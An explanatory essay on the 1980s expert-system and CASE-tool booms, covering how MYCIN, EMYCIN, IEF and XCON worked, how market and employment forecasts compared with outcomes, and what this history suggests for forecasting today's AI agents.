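# What the expert-system and CASE-tool booms teach about forecasting AI agents

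## What were expert systems and CASE tools, and how did they work?

Companies and governments bought expert systems and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools in the 1980s, hoping to automate skilled work. An expert system is a program that answers questions in a narrow field, such as which antibiotic suits an infection, by applying rules that its builders recorded from human experts. A CASE tool is software that supports or automates a stage of software development, such as drawing design diagrams or generating code. Both technologies were useful but fell far short of the forecasts, and both booms were over by the mid-1990s.

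Expert systems and CASE tools matter again because AI agents now do both kinds of work, giving specialist advice and building software, often unsupervised for long stretches. Anyone forecasting how far such agents will go needs a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the present one. These two booms are obvious candidates, and whether they belong in it depends a good deal on what the old programs did, step by step.

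### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and which drugs to treat them with. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field, and the inference engine determines which rules to apply and in what order. Most of MYCIN's knowledge was written as production rules, which are if-then statements that add a conclusion or trigger an action when their conditions hold.

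Four invented rules about a household heating system are enough to show the mechanism:

- Rule 1: if the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, then the system has lost water.
- Rule 2: if the system has lost water and there is a damp patch under a radiator, then that radiator's valve is leaking.
- Rule 3: if a radiator valve is leaking, then advise the householder to replace it.
- Rule 4: if the radiators are cold and the pump is silent, then the pump has failed.

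Suppose the householder reports that the gauge reads 0.6 bar and that there is a damp patch under the hall radiator. In forward chaining the engine starts from these facts and compares them with the if-part of every rule. Only Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds a new fact: the system has lost water. It then goes through the rules again. Rule 2 was waiting for that fact and now matches, which adds the leaking valve. On the next pass Rule 3 matches, and the advice to replace the valve appears on the screen. A further pass adds nothing and the engine stops. Rule 4 has played no part, because nobody mentioned the pump. (With four rules the order hardly matters. With several hundred, many may match at once, and the engine needs a policy for choosing among them.)

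Backward chaining starts from a suspected conclusion and works back to the facts that would establish it. Suppose the suspected conclusion is that the hall radiator's valve is leaking. The engine searches the then-parts of the rules for that conclusion and finds Rule 2, which requires lost water and a damp patch. It then tries Rule 1, which concludes that water has been lost and requires a gauge reading. No rule concludes anything about gauge readings, so the program asks the householder for one. The answer, 0.6 bar, satisfies Rule 1. The program then asks whether there is a damp patch, the householder says yes, and the program reports a leaking valve. If the gauge had read 1.5 bar, the consultation would have ended after one question.

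Forward chaining suits jobs where the facts are supplied together. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations, mainly chained forward. MYCIN mostly chained backward, and Buchanan and Shortliffe sometimes called it an evidence-gathering program because it had so many pieces of data to ask about.

The Stanford team chose this question-and-answer form partly to avoid a practical difficulty. They had first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics, but it would have needed data from three separate computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. A program that questioned the physician did not need those links, but it relied on a person to enter the facts and put the advice to use.

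Few rules in real expert systems are as clear-cut as the four above. Most are heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but guarantee nothing. Buchanan and Shortliffe illustrate the difference with a three-dial safe. Trying every combination will eventually open it, while listening for the tumblers to drop is much quicker but may fail. Medicine has few guaranteed methods, so MYCIN attached certainty factors to its conclusions, numbers for how strongly the evidence supported them, with 1.0 meaning "definite". Because every conclusion came from particular rules, the program could also show the reasoning behind its advice. The team had listed such explanations among its goals in its first grant application, in October 1973.

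An expert system's conclusions, though, depend on what its rules cover. Water spilled from a bucket under the hall radiator satisfies Rule 2 just as a leak does. *Knowledge-Based Systems* (Weigkricht and Winkelbauer, 1987), a survey from a research institute in Austria, listed the general limits during the boom: most expert systems did not learn, they could not reason from general theories or by analogy, and their performance fell rapidly outside their narrow task.

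### Why builders kept the rules apart from the engine

Anyone could rewrite all four heating rules without touching the engine. Builders kept the two separate on purpose, a design that Weigkricht and Winkelbauer trace to a staffing problem. Programmers and specialists had trouble understanding each other, and people who were both were hard to find and usually too expensive. With the knowledge stored separately, specialists could enter and correct it in their own field's terms while programmers concentrated on the engine.

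That happened only in part. Later, the same survey describes a process for building a system that centers on a knowledge engineer, a specialist who interviews experts and turns what they say into rules. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, the engineer drafted candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it, and returned to the expert to find out what needed changing.

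Separate rules made this loop faster. The MYCIN team had considered representing medical knowledge as a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, but found the material too ill-structured. The physicians could easily read and criticise individual rules, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter on the program's design. Shortliffe could also use a working prototype to quickly show them what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

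If the engine was really separate from the medical rules, it should also work on a different subject. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes a test of this in the autumn of 1974, when Bill van Melle, a member of the Stanford group, replaced the medical rules with fifteen rules about car horns that he drew from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. One of them was roughly as follows: if the horn does not sound, the relay does not click when someone presses the button, and a test lamp lights between ground and the relay's black-wire terminal, then there is a break between that terminal and ground. The engine handled the horn as it had handled infections. The test also revealed a few places where the program still assumed a medical subject, such as the occasional use of "organism" in the code to mean "cause". It was a modest test, since the horn had a simple circuit and involved no uncertainty,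 but it led to a larger project.

The result was EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", a shell: an expert system without rules, to which other people could add their own. A sample session in its manual shows how this worked. The developer names a subject (business problems), lists the things the program should ask about, and types one rule: if the problem concerns payroll and the company has more than 1,000 employees, the tool to use is "a large computer". In a trial run, the developer enters IBM, payroll, and 10,000,000 employees. The program accepts the absurd figure because the developer left the permitted range blank, and it recommends a large computer. In another run, on a different company with an inventory problem, it reports that it can reach no conclusion, because nobody had written a rule about inventory. Buyers of a shell didn't have to program an engine, but they still had to do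 all the work of finding out what the experts knew.

### How a CASE toolset turned a design into a program

CASE tools were meant to reduce the labour of software development, where backlogs of unbuilt systems had become permanent. The label was used loosely. *CASE Market and Opportunities, 1988-1993* (1988), a market research report by INPUT, remarked that every vendor of a development product seemed to have either added CASE technology or relabelled what it already sold. INPUT described a complete system as one graphical interface leading to diagramming tools, a design checker, a code generator and project management software, all working from a repository, the shared store of designs and data definitions. A set of tools connected in this way to cover the whole development process is called integrated CASE, or I-CASE. The aim was for people to build systems without writing code, or, as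 INPUT put it, "Developing a system becomes purely a specification process."

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, had to keep track of its minor property, mostly equipment and furniture worth between $300 and $5,000, and of the custodian who had signed for each item. In *Information Engineering and the Information Engineering Facility versus Rapid Application Development*, Clark (1992) modelled a small application for this task in the Information Engineering Facility (IEF), an integrated CASE (I-CASE) toolset from Texas Instruments. Clark took the application through analysis and design but generated no code, and described what IEF could do in the later stages.

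The developer starts with a data model, a diagram of the things the organisation keeps records about and the links between them. Custodians get one box and property items another. Each box has a form for details such as an item's tag number, cost, building and room, along with the length and permitted values of each field. The line between the boxes specifies that each item always has exactly one custodian, while a custodian may have many items or none. Unless the developer marks this link as transferable, IEF will not allow any later procedure to move an item from one custodian to another. Every kind of record also needs a unique identifier for each entry.

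The next step is to diagram what the system does. A hierarchy breaks the work into activities such as adding an item or correcting an entry. Action diagrams set out the steps of each procedure in a structured shorthand, and other tools set the layout and order of the screens. IEF checks the whole model for consistency. For example, it reports a record type that lacks an identifier and blocks the deletion of any field that a procedure still refers to. Because these checks only compare parts of the model with each other, they cannot reveal that the school has misdescribed its own property rules. Clark says bluntly that accurate data models come from good analysis, whatever the tool.

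All of this goes into the repository, which Texas Instruments called the Encyclopedia. Tech Monitor, a trade outlet, called that a "grandiose name for the data dictionary". The planning, analysis and design tools ran on a personal computer, the code and database generators ran on a mainframe, and the Encyclopedia linked the two. IEF then converts the data model into database tables, uses the link between custodians and items to work out which table must hold a reference to the other, and produces the complete program in C or in COBOL, the standard language of business computing at the time.

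Suppose the school later wants to record when each item's warranty runs out. The developer adds the field to the data model, puts it on the screen, adjusts the procedures that use it and generates the program again. From version 5.0 (December 1991), IEF could identify the modules of code a change affected and regenerate those. Nobody edits the COBOL by hand, because the model is the master copy. Some changes take more work. A new identifier for property items would mean converting the data model again and altering the database tables partly by hand.

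Most tools covered only part of this route. Front-end tools, also called upper CASE, support planning, analysis and logical design. They produce diagrams and specifications, which programmers then have to turn into code. Back-end tools, or lower CASE, support physical design and construction, including code generation. IEF itself was released in stages, with the design toolsets on sale in Europe while the code generator was still some months away, according to an early report in Tech Monitor. Combining tools from different makers was harder still, and their interfaces were often proprietary. In *Software Tools* (1993), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, concluded that no existing environment both supported every phase of development and could take in several vendors' tools.

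Fourth-generation languages were a quicker way to do some of the same things. The user states the wanted report, screen or query, and the system works out the steps. Clark gives a typical request, "list by customer average (invoice total)", which contains no instructions for sorting the customers, computing the averages or laying out the page. The Naval Postgraduate School already had its property system running in one of these languages, FOCUS. A staff developer had described the records in a single text file, built a working version early and improved it as users responded, without a separate diagramming stage or generated COBOL. Fourth-generation languages worked best for business records and reports. Critics doubted that they saved much time on large systems, where analysis, design and testing take most of the time. INPUT considered them only one part of CASE.

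Expert-system shells, CASE toolsets and fourth-generation languages divided the work in a similar way. The software carried out a general procedure, and people had to write a formal description of the particular case. The tools saved labour only if writing that description took less work than doing the job the old way.

### From DENDRAL to the end of both booms

Early AI researchers hoped to build a single program that could reason through any problem. The best-known attempt, the General Problem Solver, ran from 1957 to 1969 and did not achieve this. In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the biologist Joshua Lederberg tried a different approach at Stanford with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds from instrument readings. Buchanan and Shortliffe call it the first AI program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general problem-solving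 methods. MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s, and EMYCIN grew out of MYCIN. The phrase "expert system" came into general use around 1975.

The commercial boom followed in the 1980s. New companies sold shells and knowledge engineers' services. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded two firms to make Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main language of AI programming. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, in which all the major Japanese computer makers worked on machines for logical inference. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present the project as an economic threat to the United States. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and an American industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer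 Technology Corporation, took up AI research with government sponsorship. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

At a 1984 conference panel, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big projects failed, the start-ups folded and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some colleagues were already calling it the "AI winter". The term came to mean any period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after a boom. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and by the end of the decade, according to Communications of the ACM, events were unfolding much as McDermott had described. The market for expert-system software also shrank, largely because most buyers could not develop the skills to use it.

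CASE peaked a few years later. Researchers at the University of Michigan had been working on computer support for systems analysis since 1968, but the usual account is that Nastec, a Michigan software company, coined the name in 1982. Texas Instruments, which also sold AI hardware, had a prototype of IEF in 1984 and released the first commercial version in 1987. By the end of the decade, I-CASE was the goal for much of the industry. The US Department of Defense was still preparing an I-CASE contract, potentially worth more than a billion dollars, when GAO warned in June 1993 that the purchase was premature. By then, customers were moving away from the mainframes for which the big toolsets generated code, and object-oriented methods were displacing the techniques they were based on. Computer Associates ended up with many of the leading products. Texas Instruments sold IEF in 1997, and after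 several changes of owner, Broadcom was still marketing it in the 2020s as Gen. One could compare this history to the hype cycle, the claim that a new technology passes through inflated hopes and disappointment before settling into productive use.

Tool AI works out an answer or a plan and leaves the action to a person. For example, a program may recommend an antibiotic, and a physician then decides whether to prescribe it. Agent AI chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out. In a coding agent, for example, a language model reads and edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until a software task is done.

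## What was forecast, and how far off were the forecasts?

Most forecasts of the two booms were about either how much customers would spend or how much human work the software would take over. The spending forecasts are easier to check because they included figures and dates. The forecasts about work were vaguer, and at least one came true in a way we can learn very little from.

### A forecast of $8 billion

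In 1983 International Resource Development (IRD), a market research firm, estimated that year's revenue from all AI hardware, software and services at $70 million and expected it to reach $8 billion within ten years. The forecast was in a report that IRD was selling for $1,650. *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983), a post to an online discussion group, relays the figures from a magazine's notice of the report.

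The US Department of Commerce later surveyed the industry for Congress. Its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the world market in 1993 at about $900 million. To get a yearly growth rate from two figures ten years apart, divide the later one by the earlier one and take the tenth root:

- Forecast: 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114, and the tenth root of 114 is about 1.61, so growth of 61% a year.
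- Outcome: 900 ÷ 70 ≈ 13, and the tenth root of 13 is about 1.29, so growth of 29% a year.

The market grew 29% a year for a decade, which is fast for most industries, but it ended at a ninth of IRD's forecast because the shortfall compounded. Each year the market reached only about 80% of the size it would have reached from that year's starting point at IRD's growth rate, and 0.8 to the tenth power is roughly 0.11. IRD expected the market to double almost seven times, but it doubled between three and four times.

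IRD's forecast was for revenue, which normally means what customers pay suppliers, while the Commerce figure also includes systems that organisations built for themselves. Those in-house systems made up almost two-thirds of the American market. Vendors' sales came to about a third of the world total, or roughly $300 million. If that is the right comparison, the market grew by about 16% a year and reached one twenty-seventh of IRD's forecast.

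Other differences may have made the outcome look worse than it was, but they seem very unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. IRD included hardware, while Commerce defined AI as software. Hardware had been a large part of the early market. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, had sales of $69 million in its 1985 financial year, the Associated Press reported in *A Reasonable Expectation*. That is nearly as much as IRD's figure for the whole industry two years earlier. Commerce also noted that suppliers were increasingly building AI into ordinary software packages, where it was no longer identifiable as a separate product. To make up the shortfall, the uncounted sales would have to come to about $7 billion, almost eight times everything Commerce did count.

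Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a much larger estimate from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to "billions of dollars in 1988". Steady growth at IRD's rate would have produced only about $750 million by 1988, so by the textbook's figure the forecast was too low. Russell and Norvig included robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, which explains some of the gap. But billions in 1988 is still hard to reconcile with the Commerce survey, which found that vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. The survey's figures are also better documented. For example, the survey breaks down the $350 million spent in North America on expert systems and similar programs into $171 million of in-house work, $150 million in vendors' sales and licence fees,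 and about $30 million for off-the-shelf systems and embedded components.

IRD was also wrong about who the customers would be. It expected biomedical uses to be among the fastest growing and medical use to be widespread in about five years. An IRD researcher suggested that AI might eventually leave hospitals half-empty by exposing unnecessary operations. In 1993, manufacturing had the most applications, about a quarter of the total. Commerce did not list medicine among the main fields, and most of the diagnostic systems it described were for equipment such as aircraft engines, pipelines and telephone networks.

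### Sales, systems and "thinking" computers

Two years after IRD, INPUT made a more modest forecast. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) predicted that spending on AI software and services would grow about 50% a year, from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. The forecast excluded robotics, vision systems, speech recognition and hardware sold without software. INPUT told readers to assume a ten-percent margin of accuracy.

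No like-for-like count exists for 1990, but the Commerce figures for 1993 give some idea of the error. North American vendors took in slightly more than $200 million in 1993, about a quarter of what INPUT had forecast for 1990. Adding in-house systems brings the North American total to about $600 million, still a third below the forecast. Only the 1993 world total, including in-house systems, matches INPUT's forecast for 1990.

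INPUT expected shells, which it called expert systems generators, to sell first. It thought that by about 1987 firms would have used them to build applications, which they would then resell to recover their costs. It therefore forecast that spending on applications would double in that one year, from $75 million to $150 million. But its own research gave reasons to doubt that firms could resell their applications. Expert systems were hard to move from one setting to another, and vendors had very few that they could sell as packages. A shell could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run it. INPUT also warned that expert systems "may come to a grinding halt" without enough knowledge engineers.

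A companion report, INPUT's *Market Analysis* (1985), forecast that the market for application development tools would grow from $2.3 billion in 1984 to $10.3 billion in 1990, or about 28% a year. Database products would account for $6 billion of the 1990 total and fourth-generation languages, in which INPUT included expert systems, for $3.2 billion. The remaining $1.1 billion would go to other tools, mainly for quality assurance. This is hard to score as a forecast about automated programming because most of the money was for databases, which a company might buy whether or not it hoped to need fewer programmers.

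A sales forecast can also come true while the products disappoint. INPUT harshly criticized the tools whose growth it predicted. It described a "buyer beware" atmosphere, put much of the blame on vendors, and reported that reputable people considered anyone promising productivity gains of 50% to 100% or more a fraud. It thought managers with a growing backlog were looking for a magic bullet when they needed to manage their projects better.

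Some companies forecast their own use of expert systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, apparently from 1987, reported that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. Ed Mahler, who directed Du Pont's AI program, explained that the technology had become affordable and that even sophisticated systems now ran on personal computers. IBM had 50 systems and expected the number to double each year for the next few years.

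Muehlhauser quotes Russell and Norvig as saying that Du Pont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development in 1988. Time reported twice as many in use, apparently at an earlier date, so the two sources probably counted different things. Even if all 600 had gone into service, Du Pont would have needed another 1,400 in about two years to meet the forecast. The number of systems built also doesn't show how long they lasted, and the business researcher Grandon Gill later found that companies had abandoned most of the early ones.

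The consulting firm Arthur D. Little looked much further ahead. In January 1986 the Associated Press cited its estimate that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005, with electronic brains in almost every car, home and office. The market was $900 million in 1993, so it would have had to grow 140-fold in twelve years, or about 51% a year. Whether it did depends on what counts as thinking. The AP described the computers as machines that imitate the way the human brain reasons, which might exclude every computer sold in 2005. If any computer with some automatic decision-making counts, the part about cars and offices looks reasonable, but then the $126 billion has little to do with the AI industry of 1986.

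### Would computers do without programmers?

The forecasts about programmers started from a shortage of them. *End Users as Application Developers* (1979), a paper in MIS Quarterly, argued that demand for new systems far exceeded what data processing departments could supply. Assuming that a massive expansion of staff was not feasible, it proposed that users build their own systems and cut out the "programmer middle man". EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) described companies that were already encouraging this, where employees who were not programmers did some programming as part of their daily work.

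James Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) took the argument further. In the preface, quoted in Willison (2025), Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Taken literally, this was correct, since hardly anyone who buys a personal computer hires a programmer for it. But the total number of programmers can rise even as the number per computer falls, if the number of computers grows faster.

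Wasserman and Gutz (1982), in *The Future of Programming*, were more specific about dates. They expected better and more compatible tools between 1982 and 1987. By the end of the century, they expected cheap off-the-shelf software for small computers to replace much custom work, and developers to design systems by connecting well-documented, ready-made components. In the early 21st century, users would carry out common programming tasks themselves, and programmers would produce a program by specifying what it should do, in a formal language or as decision rules. They called this last stage highly speculative.

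Wasserman and Gutz were plainly right about packaged software and largely right about components. Users did take up a kind of programming, in spreadsheets and database queries. But formal specifications never became the usual way to write software, and generating programs from descriptions became common only in the 2020s, with language models that accept ordinary English. Their record is good for a 1982 paper, partly because their predictions were mostly about changes in programmers' work and did not depend on programmers disappearing.

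The assumption in the 1979 paper was much further off, because employers did expand their staff massively. Employment in American computer systems design services rose from about 410,000 in 1987 to 1.41 million in 2000, according to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Those figures include all staff at those firms, even receptionists, and exclude programmers employed by banks, manufacturers and government. Counts by occupation also rose. In one official series, in *Women, Minorities, and Persons with Disabilities in Science and Engineering* (2004), the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose with each count after the first, from 276,000 to 1.81 million over ten counts.

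The U.S. Census Bureau recoded its 1990 results to match the occupations used in 2000, which allows a closer comparison:

| Occupation | 1990 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All computer specialists | 1,393,121 | 3,095,829 | +122% |
| Computer programmers | 706,646 | 663,445 | −6% |
| Software engineers | 244,181 | 719,165 | +195% |
| Computer support specialists | 32,244 | 411,077 | +1,175% |

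Programmers and software engineers together increased by 45%. The second row alone would support a forecast of fewer programmers, but many people who wrote software in 2000 had a different job title. The boundary between the two occupations is unclear even to specialists. In *How many programmers are there?*, a discussion on a computing historian's website, the historian asks how the official statistics distinguish programmers from software developers, and considers the counts of programmers too low.

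Support jobs grew almost thirteenfold, probably in large part because the cheap computers whose spread Martin had described needed support staff even when they didn't need programmers. *The Demand for Human Resources and Skills in the 1990s* (Nichols, 1993) cited an estimate that every 25 workstations or personal computers on a local network needed one person to install, move, upgrade and troubleshoot them.

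The tools may still have saved labour. Employment might have grown even faster without them, and cheaper software may have increased the demand for it. Goodman (1996), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed automation through sophisticated software and cuts in defence spending among the reasons why job growth in the engineering and software industries had slowed since 1990. The slowdown was brief in computer systems design, where job growth fell to about 3% a year between 1990 and 1992, then averaged 14% a year from 1995 to 2000.

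Forecasters in the early 1990s did not foresee that acceleration. Nichols, who worked at IBM, told a workshop in 1991 that the need for computing professionals would keep growing, but more slowly. The same year, Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software methods, predicted massive unemployment among American programmers by the end of the decade. He blamed foreign competition and explicitly ruled out fifth-generation computers and users writing their own programs as causes. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, a later column named after his book, said the predicted unemployment had not happened yet.

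The Bureau of Labor Statistics then erred the other way. In 1998 it projected that programmers' employment would grow faster than the average for all occupations between 1996 and 2006. In FRED's *Employed full time* series, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 540,000 in 2006, although changes in job titles may again account for part of the fall.

The main forecasts and their outcomes were as follows:

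| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983 | AI revenue rises from $70 million to $8 billion | 1993 | About $900 million, including in-house systems |
| INPUT, 1985 | Spending on AI software and services rises from $115 million to $885 million | 1990 | No matching count; about $600 million in North America in 1993, including in-house systems |
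| INPUT, 1985 | Market for application development tools rises from $2.3 billion (1984) to $10.3 billion | 1990 | No matching count |
| Arthur D. Little, reported in 1986 | "Thinking" computers become a $126 billion business | 2005 | Too loosely defined to score; needed 51% growth a year from 1993 |
| Du Pont, about 1987 | Expert systems in use rise from 200 to 2,000 | 1990 | No count for 1990; 100 in use and 500 in development in 1988, by another source |
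| James Martin, 1982 | Most computers work at least partly without programmers | None given | True of personal computers, but employment in software grew |
| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | Packaged software for small computers; systems assembled from components | 2000 | Largely correct |
| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | Users program for themselves; programs come from formal specifications or rules | Early 21st century | Partly correct for users; formal specifications stayed rare |
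| Edward Yourdon, 1991 | Mass unemployment among American programmers | 2000 | Did not happen |

### Who gave warnings, and who gained from optimism?

None of the forecasts in the table required a machine as capable as a person. Muehlhauser found this typical of the decade. He read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources to advise the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, on how much to discount new AI forecasts because of old ones. He called the evidence mixed, but concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating from the growth of computing power.

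Many of the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 concern AI that can match people at most tasks. Forecasters in the 1980s overshot even on a more modest target, which could be a reason for extra doubt about the recent forecasts. But the 1980s record could also be evidence about sales of a particular kind of software and not much else. The sales totals alone cannot settle which reading is right, because they do not show why I-CASE and shells missed their forecasts.

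Plenty of people gave warnings at the time. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in the business magazine Fortune that opened with the question of whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple, narrow programs work. Patrick Winston, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worried in the article that a fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later the same journalist wrote that expert systems able to routinely outperform human experts would be much rarer than the hoopla suggested.

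The best-known warning came from Drew McDermott, who in 1984 described an AI winter as the worst case. He attributed the "deep unease" of researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years to a fear that expectations were too high. He wanted his colleagues to prevent the winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", so his warning was not an unconditional forecast.

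McDermott's worst case was too gloomy, but it was closer to the truth than IRD's central forecast. Much of what he feared happened, but funding never stopped completely. According to the Commerce Department, spending on AI research in the United States stayed just above $200 million a year from 1990, and the federal government paid for three-quarters of it. Vendors' revenues grew, but their owners gained little. Dozens of vendors entered and left the market, and four publicly held ones together lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million between 1988 and 1993.

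The analysts who made the big market forecasts had something to sell. IRD sold its report, and INPUT sold planning advice to the vendors whose markets it measured. INPUT interviewed those vendors for its AI forecast, using a questionnaire that covered the revenue growth they expected that year. Arthur D. Little had an AI applications centre, which was working on a system for NASA, and a client who believed in a $126 billion market had more reason to hire it. INPUT's list of design tools included one associated with James Martin. IBM stood to gain from any tool that cleared the backlog, because INPUT estimated that each dollar of IBM's software revenue probably brought about five dollars in hardware sales.

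Vendors sometimes claimed less for their products than customers did. The chairman of Palladian Software, whose $95,000 Financial Advisor program analysed business plans, told the Associated Press that it could not make decisions and "won't replace people". A customer, a planning director at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, thought it could replace someone with a business degree. But the chairman was selling to managers, who might well have preferred his more modest claim.

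Researchers' interests were mixed as well. Winston admitted that when funding was scarce, the field had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Some researchers also had a direct stake in the boom. Eight people with doctorates from MIT's management school, for example, had written Palladian's program. But researchers who had lived through earlier cuts knew that disappointed funders might stop paying for their work too, which gave them a reason to play down other people's products. The MIT researcher Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, showed both attitudes. In 1984 he told Fortune that expert systems largely used 20-year-old techniques which cheaper computing power had made practical. In January 1986 he told the Associated Press that machines with emotions were "just a matter of time", but he gave no date, so nothing in the next decade could prove him wrong.

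## What did expert systems achieve, and why were most abandoned?

The best-known commercial success among expert systems was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' computer orders. It began as a university prototype of about 250 rules, entered regular use in January 1980 and had 6,200 rules by 1987. Most other expert systems of the time lasted only a few years. The work of keeping XCON useful helps explain why other companies abandoned their systems.

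### How XCON took over the configuration of orders

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. The VAX-11/780, the first model XCON handled, typically had about 90 components, and Digital supported some 420 for it. Some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors corrected the orders and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that this caused a bottleneck that many earlier programs had failed to remove.

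Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. (Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter, is a different person.) His program, which the university called R1 and Digital called XCON, took an order as input and produced the diagrams. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives an example of a rule that applies when the program is assigning devices to controllers. If it finds an unassigned disk drive with two ports and two free controllers of the right type, it assigns the drive to both controllers.

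In a test on 50 orders, XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules to each. After each rule, it had an average of three rules that it could apply next, so exploring the alternatives would have taken far too long. XCON seldom had to explore them, because it could place each component correctly the first time if it dealt with the components in a suitable order. The main exception was one group of circuit modules, for which it sometimes had to try several sequences.

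The choice of computer was also lucky. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components as the computer XCON began with, and vaguer rules for combining them. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott wrote that Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if he had started with the PDP-11.

McDermott demonstrated the prototype in April 1979 and guessed that it had about half the rules it needed. By September it had three times as many as in April, because the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. In 1980 he counted 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuration and the rest were general rules needed to apply them. Histories often give 480 as the total for the first release.

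In October and November 1979, six experts checked XCON's output on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that people doing the job did not normally work out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults and ran the orders again. The experts were extremely impressed, and Digital began using the program in a factory, where the former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 checked its diagrams before the technicians used them.

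Digital had expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly in the factories, but between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. An engineer traced the reports in roughly equal numbers to five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the input, and complaints about configurations that were in fact correct. Only the first three were faults in XCON, which implies it got about 24% of orders wrong.

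That may have been no worse than in the test, where 12 mistakes in 50 orders could have affected up to 24% of them. The faulty assumption was that correcting those 12 would leave few others. McDermott attributed the remaining mistakes to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

XCON did improve. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and put the savings at $25 million a year. Digital claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system, according to Communications of the ACM. Writers of the time credited XCON with cutting months from delivery times by removing a long stage of review and testing.

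Outsiders had little evidence against which to check such figures. Sviokla (1989) remarked in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* that little of the research on these systems evaluated their effect on the performance of the companies using them. Digital also had a commercial reason to report success, because it had been the main supplier of computers to AI researchers in the 1970s and XCON made it look like a leading practitioner. Still, Digital would not have run 80,000 orders through XCON if it had found the program useless, so the savings were probably large, even if the exact sum is doubtful.

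### The cost of keeping XCON correct

McDermott estimated that XCON took slightly less than one person-year to reach the point where it could begin to replace human experts. Keeping it working took many more people. In 1980 Digital set up a support group of 12: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. By 1989, 59 technical staff were maintaining Digital's internal expert systems.

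| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---:|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and corrections added |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over maintenance |
| By 1985 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 models built in the United States |
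| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor |

Some of XCON's growth came from requests that nobody had planned for. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it did this. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. The factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the parts XCON had added was no help. McDermott's team added some 50 rules so that XCON could configure such orders twice, with and without the missing parts. About 100 more rules dealt with customers' special requirements, and another 100 with the layout of the room. Until then XCON had laid out every computer in a straight line, assuming unlimited space, so it could not always work out how long the cables should be.

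The new rules required almost no change to the existing ones, as advocates of rule-based programs had promised. But adding rules piecemeal also made the rule base convoluted. When McDermott's team rewrote the program in 1980, they removed about 150 rules by cutting redundancy, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying methods. He already expected to need another rewrite.

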